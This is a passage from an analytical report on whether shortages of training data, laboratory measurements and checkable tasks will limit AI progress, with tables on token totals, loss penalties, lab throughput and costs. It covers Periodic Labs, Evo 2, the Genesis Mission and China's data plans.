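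Storing the aim and the procedure is difficult. Liam Fedus, who used to run post-training at OpenAI, co-founded the Californian start-up Periodic Labs. According to 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), he considers a twenty-year-old simulation file almost useless by itself, because nobody can tell what the researchers wanted to find out or whether they succeeded. Periodic first asked its scientists to wear cameras, but they disliked this, so the company switched to voice notes and uploaded notebooks. At the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, a model has written notebook entries, according to Riddle's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026).

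The clearest published test of whether such records help comes from drug formulation. *Evidence-Grounded Agentic Formulation Development in an Autonomous Laboratory* (Bannigan, 2026) describes Andromeda 2, an AI agent that designs mixtures to help the body absorb poorly soluble drugs and tests them in a miniature automated laboratory. The study compared it with an older statistical model and a conventional plan of experiments, all on the same budget. The table gives the results for the cancer drug paclitaxel. The last column measures how much of the drug stayed in solution over time.

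| Method | High-performing mixtures | Mixtures that met all four targets | Median drug in solution (mg·min/mL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andromeda 2 | 50% | 12 | 70.1 |
| Andromeda 1 (older model) | 17% | 6 | 12.0 |
| Conventional plan | 2% | 0 | 3.5 |

The best mixtures from the two Andromeda systems were about equally good on that last measure, so the new agent's advantage was mainly that it found good mixtures more often. In a separate comparison, giving the agent access to the laboratory's own records raised the average amount of drug in solution by 34%. The agent consulted these records as it worked, so a laboratory's data can be useful without entering a training corpus.

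### Published results and plans

Periodic has also trained a model on its measurements. In September 2026 it released Neon, which has about a trillion parameters and interprets X-ray diffraction patterns. 机器之心 reports that Neon beat GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic built. This is good evidence that laboratory data teaches a model to interpret that kind of measurement. It is weaker evidence of general ability, as with Intern-S1-Pro's lead on biology tasks, because the rival model had probably not been trained for the task.

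Periodic Labs' larger aim, an AI scientist that makes discoveries, is still a plan. When it launched in 2025 with $300 million, the company said each experiment could produce gigabytes of data, along with failed results (quoted in Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'*, 2025). Its investor a16z argues in *Investing in Periodic Labs* that published values for formation enthalpy, the heat released or absorbed when a compound forms from its elements, are too noisy to train a good predictive model.

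Other companies are investing on a similar scale. On 1 December 2026, Amazon committed up to $100 million to a programme with Lila Sciences, whose robotic laboratories will test coolants, fuels, packaging and quantum materials, according to Newsroom America. Anthropic opened a biology laboratory in September (Deutscher, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*, 2026).

An earlier project shows how automation can put wrong labels into training data. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley reported that their A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. But a mixture of two known crystals can produce a diffraction pattern that looks like that of a new one, and people who inspected the patterns by hand found that 12% of the identifications were wrong. The team reduced its claim to 36 compounds in a January 2026 correction, according to Helix, a science magazine at Northwestern University.

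### What genomes and cells can teach

Biology already has enormous public datasets, and the genome model Evo 2 is a good test of what they contain. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, released it with partners in February 2025. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion bases of DNA, from bacteria to plants and animals, with one token per base. By the 6ND formula, training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly four times Chinchilla's compute.

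Each of those DNA tokens has much less structure for a model to learn than a token of text does. DNA has only four bases, so random guessing gives a loss of 1.39, and even a perfect model could reduce it by no more than that. With a vocabulary of 32,000 text tokens, random guessing gives a loss of 10.4, and good models get below 2.

Harmful mutations tend to die out, so the genomes that survive are a record of which changes an organism can tolerate. Evo 2 was trained on such genomes, and researchers can use it to judge a mutation by comparing the probabilities it gives to the normal and altered sequences. On variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, Evo 2 separated harmless from potentially harmful changes with over 90% accuracy.

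However, *生物基础模型（Bio AI Models）训练数据的探讨* (2026), an investor's essay on 虎嗅网, points out that sequences do not record how tightly an antibody binds its target or whether a protein would make a practical drug. Researchers have to measure those properties. The genomes collected so far also come from a small fraction of living species.

Cell data comes closer to recording cause and effect. Tahoe-100M, which the company now called Tahoe Therapeutics released in February 2025, covers 100 million cells from 50 cancer cell lines treated with about 1,100 drugs. It records how active each gene was in each cell. Researchers can turn a cell into text for a language model by listing its gene names from most to least active. Assuming 1,000 names per cell and one token per name, the dataset would contain 100 billion tokens. But much of it is repetition, because it has only about 55,000 combinations of drug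 and cell line, with roughly 1,800 cells for each. Cancer cells in a dish are also a limited guide to healthy tissue or to patients.

Early cell models did poorly on the most important test, predicting how a cell responds when it is altered. In a 2025 comparison in Nature Methods, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders found that none of the deep-learning models they tested predicted the effect of altering two genes together better than simply adding the genes' separate effects. Several of the models had been pretrained on unaltered cells, which may be why. Arc later reported that State, a model trained partly on Tahoe-100M, did beat simple methods. If so, models may learn more from a smaller set of experiments that alter cells than from a vast number of observations of unaltered ones.

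### Specialised and general models

Evo 2 and the cell models do not learn from ordinary prose, so their results are not evidence about language models. A 2025 project by Google and Yale is more relevant because the researchers further trained Gemma, Google's family of open-weight language models, on biological text and cells written as gene names. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, predicted that the drug silmitasertib would help the immune system recognise tumour cells if a little interferon was present, and laboratory tests on human cells confirmed this.

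So measurements can give a language model new scientific skills, but it is unclear whether they improve its reasoning elsewhere. Nobody seems to have published the obvious test, which is to train two general models that differ only in whether they saw laboratory data, then compare them on unrelated tasks. Researchers needed dozens of similar runs to find even small effects from code. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* reports no notable signs that language models generalise to new kinds of task, and predicts that gaps in science will close only when developers have structured experiment logs, simulations or tools that record the research process. If that is right, laboratory data would help mainly with the sciences it covers.

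### Batch effects and missing context

Combining results from many laboratories is harder than combining web pages. Each laboratory has its own instruments, chemicals and practices, which shift its measurements in a consistent direction. Biologists call these differences batch effects. If one hospital supplies all the healthy samples and another all the diseased ones, a model can separate the two groups perfectly using only differences between the hospitals' measurements.

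More data does not remove the problem unless it comes from more places. Suppose each laboratory adds a fixed shift with a standard deviation of b, and each sample adds random noise with a standard deviation of s. With k laboratories and n samples from each, the typical error of the overall average is:

√(b²/k + s²/(k × n))

If b and s are both 1, 10,000 samples from one laboratory give an error of 1.0, almost all of it from that laboratory's shift. 10,000 samples spread over 100 laboratories give an error of 0.1. This assumes that the shifts are independent, which they may not be if the laboratories all use the same faulty kit.

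To measure how chemistry results differ between laboratories, four American laboratories tested the same catalyst, which turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. Penn State's *Variations between labs can misinform scientific AI models, team reports* (2026) says the study was the first of its kind for solid catalysts of this sort. How much the results varied depended on how far the laboratories had standardised their procedures and equipment, and the researchers warn that AI models need to account for this variation.

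Published descriptions often lack the detail needed to correct for it. Fedus says that "we synthesised this material" can hide a million small choices, and that two groups running the same experiment may reach different conclusions. The essay in 虎嗅网 adds that biological benchmarks often share batch effects with the training data, and when they do, a high score may partly reflect those effects. It suggests that data from 100 patients with a known clinical outcome could be far more useful than data from 10,000 with a loosely related marker. This is an investor's judgement, not a measured result, but it fits the experience with cell models.

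### The speed and cost of checks

DeepSeek reported that training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 chips. In that time, programs marked 5.3 million attempts, or roughly 640,000 a day. The 198 hours include the time the model spent writing its answers and learning from the marks.

*Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, describes a robotic experiment at the University of Toronto that made quantum dots (tiny light-emitting crystals) in 96 small wells kept at 60 °C for eight hours. Even if preparation and measurement took no time, one such set-up could finish only three batches a day.

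| Check | Results per day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Programs marking R1-Zero's answers | 640,000 | 5.3 million attempts in 198 hours |
| 96-well robotic experiment | At most 288 | Three batches of 96 |
| A-Lab | 2.4 claimed compounds | 41 compounds in 17 days, before the correction |

The programs were more than 2,200 times faster than the 96-well experiment, which would need 50 years to produce 5.3 million results. The difference in cost is probably large too. At $2 per chip-hour, R1-Zero's training cost about $200,000, or 4 cents per marked attempt. If each well cost $10 to prepare, run and measure (an assumed figure), the same number of results would cost $53 million.

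Buying more robots doesn't shorten an eight-hour reaction. R1-Zero's training involved 10,400 parameter updates, about one every 69 seconds. At one update per eight-hour experiment, the same number would take nine and a half years, however many wells ran in parallel. If each experiment took three months, as tests on animals or long-lasting materials easily can, the model would get four updates a year. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) therefore argues that AI systems for biomedicine must learn from feedback that is sparse, delayed and noisy.

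The comparison is somewhat unfair to laboratories, because a diffraction pattern contains much more information than a right-or-wrong mark. Simulations can also rule out many poor ideas before anyone tests them, and Periodic chose to start with materials partly because good simulators exist. Soon after the company's first small laboratory was running, its scientists said they had more data than they could make sense of without help.

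Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) describes laboratories that run around the clock but still depend on people to repair the robots.

### The Genesis Mission

The US government owns laboratories and instruments that no AI company could easily copy. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to double American scientific productivity within a decade. The order launching it (White House, 2025) gave the Department of Energy, which leads the mission, 120 days, until late March 2026, to identify a first set of data and models, and 240 days to review the robotic laboratories available to it.

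In slides presented that March, the Department of Energy (2026) mentioned common practices for AI-ready data and a team of "data detectives" to find out what data existed and where. The department apparently had no complete inventory of its own measurements. Researchers will reach the data through the American Science Cloud, a platform that connects datasets, models and computing across the department's laboratories (Department of Energy, *American Science Cloud*). Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory, is providing petabytes of storage (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). The first funding round gave 342 organisations access, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research*.

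By its first anniversary, the Genesis Mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions and $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from its partners, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). Washenko's *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (2026) gives a figure of $5 billion for the whole mission. Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026) says that Darío Gil, who runs the mission, rejects reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it.

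These totals measure activity and spending, not how much usable training data the mission has produced, and raw data volume is no better a guide. An X-ray laser at SLAC, a national laboratory in California, will produce up to 40 terabytes of data a second, according to AZoM's *SLAC’S Premier Facilities And Record-Setting Datasets Fuel DOE Genesis Mission* (2026). At about 4 bytes per token, FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens equal a second and a half of that output. The Rubin Observatory, which SLAC helps to run, will collect up to 30 petabytes over ten years. Like the astronomy data that Villalobos and colleagues considered, most of the data from both facilities is repetitive and of unproven value to a language model.

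The best argument for the programme is the Protein Data Bank, a much smaller collection. According to IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, Brookhaven National Laboratory began the archive that became the data bank, and Google DeepMind later used it to train AlphaFold, its model for predicting protein structures. The precedent supports public investment in carefully described measurements, but scientists spent about half a century adding structures to the archive, and the result was a specialised model.

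### China's national datasets

China's developers also face a shortage of text in their own language. Chinese accounts for 1.3% of web content and English for 49%, according to W3Techs figures cited in Stan (2026), *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*. If the same share applied to Epoch AI's estimate of 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web, there would be 6.6 trillion tokens of Chinese before filtering and perhaps 0.7 to 2.7 trillion afterwards. This estimate is very rough because W3Techs counts websites, not the amount of text on them. Much Chinese writing is also on apps such as WeChat and Douyin, which do not share their data with outside developers, and Chinese publishers have begun to forbid AI training.

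Chinese companies have built the best open-weight models despite the shortage, because they can also train on English and code. The shortage matters more for knowledge of Chinese law, culture and daily life, which English pages cover poorly.

On 8 June 2026, the National Data Administration published a draft plan for a national supply of validated datasets by 2028. According to Jiang (2026), in *The world faces an AI data crunch*, the sectors covered include scientific research, manufacturing, farming, energy, transport, finance, healthcare, education, robotics and self-driving vehicles. The datasets would combine text, code, images, audio and video. Judging by that list of sectors, the plan would produce mainly industrial and scientific records, so it may help specialised models more than it eases the shortage of Chinese prose.

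On 14 September 2026, Shanghai launched a platform to collect and share data from its research projects. It already held 6,255 datasets from 1,550 projects in 52 fields, totalling more than 32 terabytes, according to 张 (2026), in *数据正成为AI科研生产力关键支柱*. SLAC's laser could produce that much raw data in less than a second. Shanghai's datasets come in 702 formats, about one for every nine datasets, so developers would have to do a lot of conversion before training a model on them together.

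At the launch forum, Yang Jinlong, president of Tongji University, described four barriers between datasets: different types of measurement, inconsistent labels, a lack of common standards, and no good way to exchange data. He proposed recording data in a complete and standard form from the start. For data that its owners cannot release, he suggested federated learning, in which each institution trains a model on its own records and shares only what the model has learned.

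## What data limits imply for forecasts of AI progress

Many forecasts of AI progress start from computing power and include data only as a date when human text will run out. In the two years since the 2024 forecast, the largest published training runs have grown more slowly than it assumed, and they still use far less text than its estimate of the total stock. Models improved quickly anyway, so the date is a poor guide to when progress might slow.

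### Published training runs against the forecasts

Epoch AI forecast in 2022 that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. Demand did grow as forecast, and in 2024 Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens exceeded the estimated stock of about 11 trillion. But the supply of usable text was larger than forecast, because developers had found that well-filtered web pages could stand in for books and papers.

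In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues forecast that developers would exhaust an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens between 2026 and 2032, with datasets growing 2.4-fold a year. The forecast has not yet been confirmed or refuted. At that growth rate, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would reach about 58 trillion in 2026 (10 × 2.4²), while starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion would give about 86 trillion.

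No developer has published a total that high. The table uses figures from *Kimi K2* (2025), SiliconANGLE (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026). It also includes Alibaba's figure for Qwen3 and the totals given earlier for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The figure for Inkling, an open-weight model from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, comes from the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

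| Model | Date | Training tokens | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 trillion | Some text written by models |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 30.5 trillion | Kimi K2's tokens plus 15 trillion of text and other media |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | The smaller V4-Flash had 32 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 20 trillion | Some text written by models |
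| Inkling | July 2026 | 45 trillion | Text, images, audio and video |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 trillion | Over 15 trillion in other models' tokens |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 2026 | 30 trillion | – |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 45 trillion | – |

Between Llama 3 in April 2024 and Inkling in July 2026, the largest published token total tripled, or grew about 1.6-fold a year. Most of that growth came in the first twelve months, with Alibaba reaching 36 trillion tokens by April 2025. A developer that starts from 45 trillion and increases its total 2.4-fold a year would reach 300 trillion in autumn 2028, or in about the middle of 2030 at 1.6-fold a year. Both dates fall within the forecast's range.

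These totals overstate how much human text developers have used, because they include repeated passes, generated text and, for Inkling, other media. They are also not exactly comparable, because Motif 3's tokenizer can merge several common words into one token and so produces fewer tokens from the same text.

The supply may be larger than the forecast assumed. Microsoft's technical paper on its MAI-Thinking-1 model, quoted by Willison, describes a crawl of about 1.2 trillion web pages. Epoch AI's median estimate for Google's index was 250 billion pages, with 1.2 trillion at the top of its range. Filters for adult content, piracy and heavily AI-written sites left 794 billion pages, which would hold about 1,400 trillion tokens at the average page length Epoch AI used. Deduplication and quality filters would probably remove most of that. Even a stock five times as large as the forecast assumed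 would last only 22 months longer at 2.4-fold annual growth.

New human writing adds relatively little. Nvidia's latest collection of new GitHub code, which runs to September 2025, contains 173 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number used to train Nemotron 3 Ultra. Some developers also go to considerable trouble to get text that is not online. In 2026 the news site 404 Media hid a tracking device in a bulk order of books and followed it to an Amazon building in Las Vegas. According to Willison, workers there scan books destructively for AI training.

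Nobody outside the companies can check the forecast for closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose only that they used more than 10 trillion tokens of text, and outsiders could not work out the total from the training compute without also knowing the model's size. If a developer used 2 × 10^26 FLOP for pretraining, an assumed figure about 20 times DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, the 6ND formula would give very different totals for two plausible model sizes. A model with 200 billion active parameters would train on about 170 trillion tokens, more than half the estimated stock, while one with a trillion active parameters would train on 33 trillion.

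Open-weight developers can also keep their training data secret. Moonshot AI did not disclose the training datasets for Kimi K3 when it launched the model in July 2026, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. K3 has 104 billion active parameters. One guess is that it trained on about 50 trillion tokens, assuming Moonshot kept Kimi K2's ratio of training tokens to active parameters.

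### What a fixed supply does to loss

The table shows the Chinchilla formula's data penalty (the loss due to limited text) with the original constants and with the corrected ones in *Chinchilla Scaling*.

| Training tokens | Data penalty, original fit | Data penalty, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 0.084 | 0.032 |
| 45 trillion | 0.062 | 0.021 |
| 300 trillion | 0.036 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 trillion | 0.026 | 0.007 |

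Increasing the training text from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens would lower the predicted loss by 0.048 on the original fit and 0.021 on the corrected one. The step from Gopher to Chinchilla, which raised the MMLU score from 60.0% to 67.6%, lowered the predicted loss by 0.057 on the original fit and 0.026 on the corrected one. On either fit, the twentyfold increase in text would lower the loss by about four fifths as much as that step did.

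When the text runs out, a developer can still enlarge the model. At the compute-optimal point, a little extra compute lowers the loss equally whether it goes into parameters or into text, so putting all of it into parameters is at first almost as effective as splitting it between the two. The next table starts from a model with 15 trillion parameters trained on 300 trillion tokens and uses the corrected fit. The years assume that training compute grows fourfold annually.

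| Extra compute | Years | Fall in loss, model and text both grow | Fall in loss, only the model grows | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0048 | 95% |
| 16 times | 2 | 0.0090 | 0.0078 | 86% |
| 256 times | 4 | 0.0145 | 0.0108 | 74% |

This calculation suggests that running out of data would slow progress by a slowly increasing amount. That is probably too optimistic, because Muennighoff and colleagues found that surplus parameters lose their value much sooner than the Chinchilla formula implies. The first row also requires a 60-trillion-parameter model, which would be very expensive to run.

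DeepSeek's V4 models are an example of a larger model learning more from nearly the same text. The scores below are for base models, before post-training. FACTS Parametric and SimpleQA Verified test factual recall, and BigCodeBench tests programming.

| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
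| FACTS Parametric | 27.1 | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| MATH | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| BigCodeBench | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |

V4-Pro trained on only 3% more tokens than V4-Flash but answered almost twice as many of the factual questions. The larger model evidently learned much of the text's content that the smaller one had missed. Factual recall may depend on model size more than other skills do, since the gains on the other tests were far smaller.

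All these loss figures extrapolate well beyond the original experiments, and the Chinchilla formula may not hold that far out, so their third decimal place deserves little weight in a forecast. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a replacement formula and compares the two on several published sets of training runs. On one set, the Chinchilla formula's error in predicting runs with more data was 1.98, against 0.88 for the new formula. The new formula was also more accurate in most of the other comparisons. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) found systematic errors in the most widely used way of fitting such curves. These errors get worse when parameters and tokens have different exponents.

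### Why loss does not translate directly into capability

A fall of 0.01 in loss means that the model gives the correct token about 1% more probability on average. Most tokens in a document are easy or arbitrary, but a few, such as the choice of method in a proof, decide whether the whole answer is right. The average doesn't show how much the model improved on those few tokens, so forecasters can learn little from it about whether the model will get more answers right.

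Small improvements in accuracy also compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 200-step task 13% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. A reduction in loss too small to notice on a chart could therefore nearly triple the success rate, or have no effect if the model only got better at predicting text irrelevant to the task, such as advertisements.

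The DeepSeek scores show that a single number can be very misleading. V4-Pro was trained on more than twice as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3, the model from which V3.2 descends. It beat V3.2 on almost every test, but its BigCodeBench score was nearly five points lower. The developers had also changed the data mixture, with more long documents and more text in other languages.

Post-training further weakens the relationship between loss and skill at real work. The company behind the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model by training Kimi K2.5 further on a mixture dominated by code, then applying reinforcement learning. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test on a smaller Qwen model at three levels of further pretraining, in which lower loss on code led to better results after reinforcement learning. The report calls the connection an area of active research. Three data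 points from one model are too few to produce a formula that predicts skill at real work from loss.

### How much algorithmic progress is better data

Forecasters usually divide AI progress into growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", meaning anything that lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (90% interval 2 to 22 months), a 2.8-fold gain a year. A later review, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, puts the rate at around tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

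The uncertainty is this wide partly because companies rarely publish their training compute. Estimates can depend heavily on a small choice. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale. Its estimate of algorithmic progress was much higher when the researchers used Llama 3.1 to work out how compute affects capability than when they used the first two generations of Llama.

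A tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but their designs do not look different enough to explain such a gain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge pointed out that Qwen3 performs vastly better than Llama 2, from 2023, with practically the same architecture. He attributed the improvement to larger datasets aimed at the skills developers test. Millidge had no measurements, but he proposed an experiment that would train old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

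The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website later published an experiment of this kind, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. It combined seven model designs from 2019 to 2025 with seven public corpora from the same period and measured how much less compute each combination needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy tests. The first two totals are for budgets of 10^19 FLOP, and the combined total is calculated from the published yearly rate.

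| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Saving in compute | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 12.0-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Model design and training method | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold |
| Both together | About 15-fold | 1.57-fold |

When the two gains are measured separately, better data accounts for about two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If the two gains multiplied, however, the combined saving would be 44-fold instead of 15-fold. This gap suggests either that the savings overlap or that the individual figures are quite noisy. The researchers, however, describe the gains as mostly independent because adding the two effects explains 88% of the variation in scores.

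The experiment was also tiny, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used nearly a million times more compute than the experiment's largest runs. Small models benefit most from strict filtering because they have little capacity to spare for low-quality text. The researchers add that newer designs mainly helped by making very large runs possible, which a small test cannot measure. The results also depend on the choice of tests. Models trained on The Pile did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText on questions that favor ordinary English prose.

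*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) points to scale as another explanation. According to Epoch AI, it found that a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, although the experiments stopped at 10^18. Most of this gain comes from the move to transformers and from the Chinchilla rule. The Chinchilla rule was a decision to train on more text, so developers could get that part of the gain only because they had unused text.

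*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that architecture contributed most to the gains in training speedruns, which are contests to reach a set loss as fast as possible. This is limited evidence against the data explanation, because the rules of the best-known speedrun fix the training text, so better data could not have contributed there.

A forecaster who extends the trend in algorithmic progress therefore assumes, perhaps without realising it, a steady supply of better data. Most of the corpora in the Patel experiment are different selections from Common Crawl, and developers can gain only so much by choosing more carefully from the same pages. AI systems may bring developers to that limit sooner. Ryan Greenblatt, whom the researchers cite, observes that much of this work consists of trying a change to the data, training a model and comparing scores, which automated researchers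 could do. The experiment did not measure gains from rewriting, expert work or checkable tasks.

### Competing views of data and progress

In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start Safe Superintelligence, told the NeurIPS AI conference that the field had reached "peak data". He compared data to a fossil fuel, because there is only one internet, and predicted that pretraining in its existing form would end. He also named agents, synthetic data and longer reasoning as possible successors, so he was not forecasting an end to AI progress. The best later evidence for his view is that published token totals grew slowly after early 2025.

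That slow growth may, however, simply mean that developers did not need more text. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Under the Chinchilla rule, data grows with the square root of compute. If training compute grew as fast as chip sales, datasets would need to grow only 1.6-fold a year, which is almost exactly the observed rate.

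Epoch AI has argued since 2024 that compute and substitutes for human text can sustain AI progress to 2030. Its report on scaling through 2030 concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then and that electricity and chips were more likely than data to limit scaling. Under the Chinchilla rule, such a run would need about 820 trillion tokens, nearly three times the estimated stock of human text, so the argument depends on other media and generated text making up the difference.

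Spending has grown as this argument requires. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. This growth shows that companies expect compute to remain worth buying, but it is not evidence that substitutes for new data work at hundreds of trillions of tokens, a scale at which the experiments on repetition and rewriting offer little guidance.

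Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face argues in *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* that each skill improves when developers gather enough good data for it, and that scale alone has produced no fundamentally new abilities since GPT-3. On this view, the total token count is the wrong thing to forecast.

Nvidia's report on Nemotron 3 Ultra contains an example of what von Werra means. The team trained a smaller, partly trained model on another 100 billion tokens that included new legal datasets, and its average score on LegalBench, a set of legal tasks, rose from 64.6 to 74.7. Several of those datasets imitate particular LegalBench tasks, though, so some of the gain comes from training on material that resembles the test. Millidge makes a similar complaint about the whole field, comparing recent models to children whose parents have drilled them for an exam.

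Von Werra also argues that skills spread between companies, because competitors can train on the output of any model they can query. If so, open-weight models should stay close behind closed ones. They do, at least in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026.

A direct test of von Werra's main claim would use a model whose training data contains nothing about a given field. Talkie is a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, and its developers plan to use it this way. One of their early tests gives models trained on pre-1931 text a few example Python programs and measures how well they write new ones. If a model with nothing about computing in its training data could learn to program well from a few examples, that would be strong evidence against von Werra's claim.

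### The record of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best score on its capability index, which is based on the common scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had been rising nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as before. If a shortage of fresh text had slowed AI as a whole, the index should have flattened in 2025. Epoch AI's review of software progress also reports that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and gives better data as the more likely explanation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3's pretraining makes 2.5 times better use of compute than Kimi K2's did a year earlier, and credits data recipes with part of this gain.

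An index can rise because developers train for the tests it contains. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks this exaggerates progress only slightly, because models generalise to some extent.

The acceleration counts against a simple reading of peak data, in which progress slows when growth in the supply of text slows. It fits Sutskever's prediction fairly well, since reasoning models and reinforcement learning arrived at the same time. It is also consistent with both Epoch AI's position and von Werra's, and the differences between fields are more helpful in choosing between them.

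By autumn 2026, AI systems had proved several famous conjectures. The share of mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. In biology, 17% of preprints acknowledge a language model, but this figure includes any acknowledged use, and many of those biologists may only have wanted help with their prose. Published results from AI-driven laboratories, such as more reliable drug mixtures and better reading of diffraction patterns, are useful but much more modest than the proofs.

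The amount of human text cannot explain why models are further ahead in mathematics than in science, because mathematics has less of it. The best public collection of mathematical web pages has 133 billion tokens, while scientific papers total between 1 and 2 trillion. Formal proof languages have even less text. The main library for Lean, the most popular one, has roughly two million lines, or a few tens of millions of tokens, yet models now write long proofs in Lean.

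How easily answers can be checked explains both facts better. A computer can check a proof in seconds, so a model can make millions of attempts and learn from those that work. Von Werra would reply that the successful attempts are data, and he does mention that computers can check mathematics. The disagreement still matters for forecasts. Forecasters should count tokens if existing data is the limit. But if checking is the limit, a field with almost no text can advance quickly once somebody builds a reliable way to check answers.

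The ease of checking answers doesn't fully explain where models are strong or weak. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model that beats two versions of GPT-5.6 at simulated banking tasks but is weakest at expert scientific reasoning. Kimi K3 has a similar profile. *Kimi K3*, a summary of Moonshot's technical report, gives its score on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, as 23.4%, compared with 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither science test requires a laboratory, and the answers can be marked right or wrong. Closed developers may have bought more questions and worked answers from scientists, which would support von Werra, or they may just have larger models.

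Developers' priorities may be another cause of the gap. Developers sell coding tools and have used mathematics to measure reasoning for years, so both fields have received far more effort than chemistry. Laboratory programmes began in earnest only in 2025, and the gap could narrow as their results arrive.

### Modelling data by field

Forecasting a single exhaustion date means assuming that all tokens are interchangeable and that new ones are free until they run out. A more realistic forecast would give each field its own supply, price and delay. The table uses the earlier figures for the relevant training runs and laboratories.

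| Field | Existing human text | Source of new data | Cost of one result | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 133 billion tokens in the best public web corpus | Problems with known answers, formal proofs | 4 cents (R1-Zero) | Seconds |
| Software | A few trillion tokens at most | Repositories with tests | About $3.50 (MiMo-V2.6-Pro) | Minutes to hours |
| Office work | Mostly private | Tasks and rubrics written by experts | About $100 per expert hour (assumed) | Minutes to days |
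| Laboratory science | 1 to 2 trillion tokens of papers | Experiments | $10 per well (assumed) | Hours to months |

For the last three fields, the forecaster then needs two estimates, which are simple to write down and hard to fill in:

- Cost = number of results × cost of one result
- Time = number of training rounds × time for one round

The number of rounds of experiments can matter more than the number of results. R1-Zero's 10,400 small updates would take years in a laboratory, but MiMo-V2.6-Pro learned in 30 large updates, with about 25,000 attempts in each. A laboratory that copied MiMo's schedule with eight-hour experiments would need to run around 260 plates of 96 wells in parallel. If preparation and measurement took no time, it could finish in ten days for about $7.5 million at the assumed price. If each experiment took three months, the same 30 rounds would take seven and a half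 years, regardless of how much the laboratory spent.

Running out of general web text affects every field slightly, so forecasts need to treat it separately. The calculation with the corrected Chinchilla fit suggests that larger pretraining runs would lose 5% of their gain in the first year and about a quarter after four years. Given the evidence on surplus parameters, a cautious forecaster would assume a larger loss and spread the probability of its starting date over several years.

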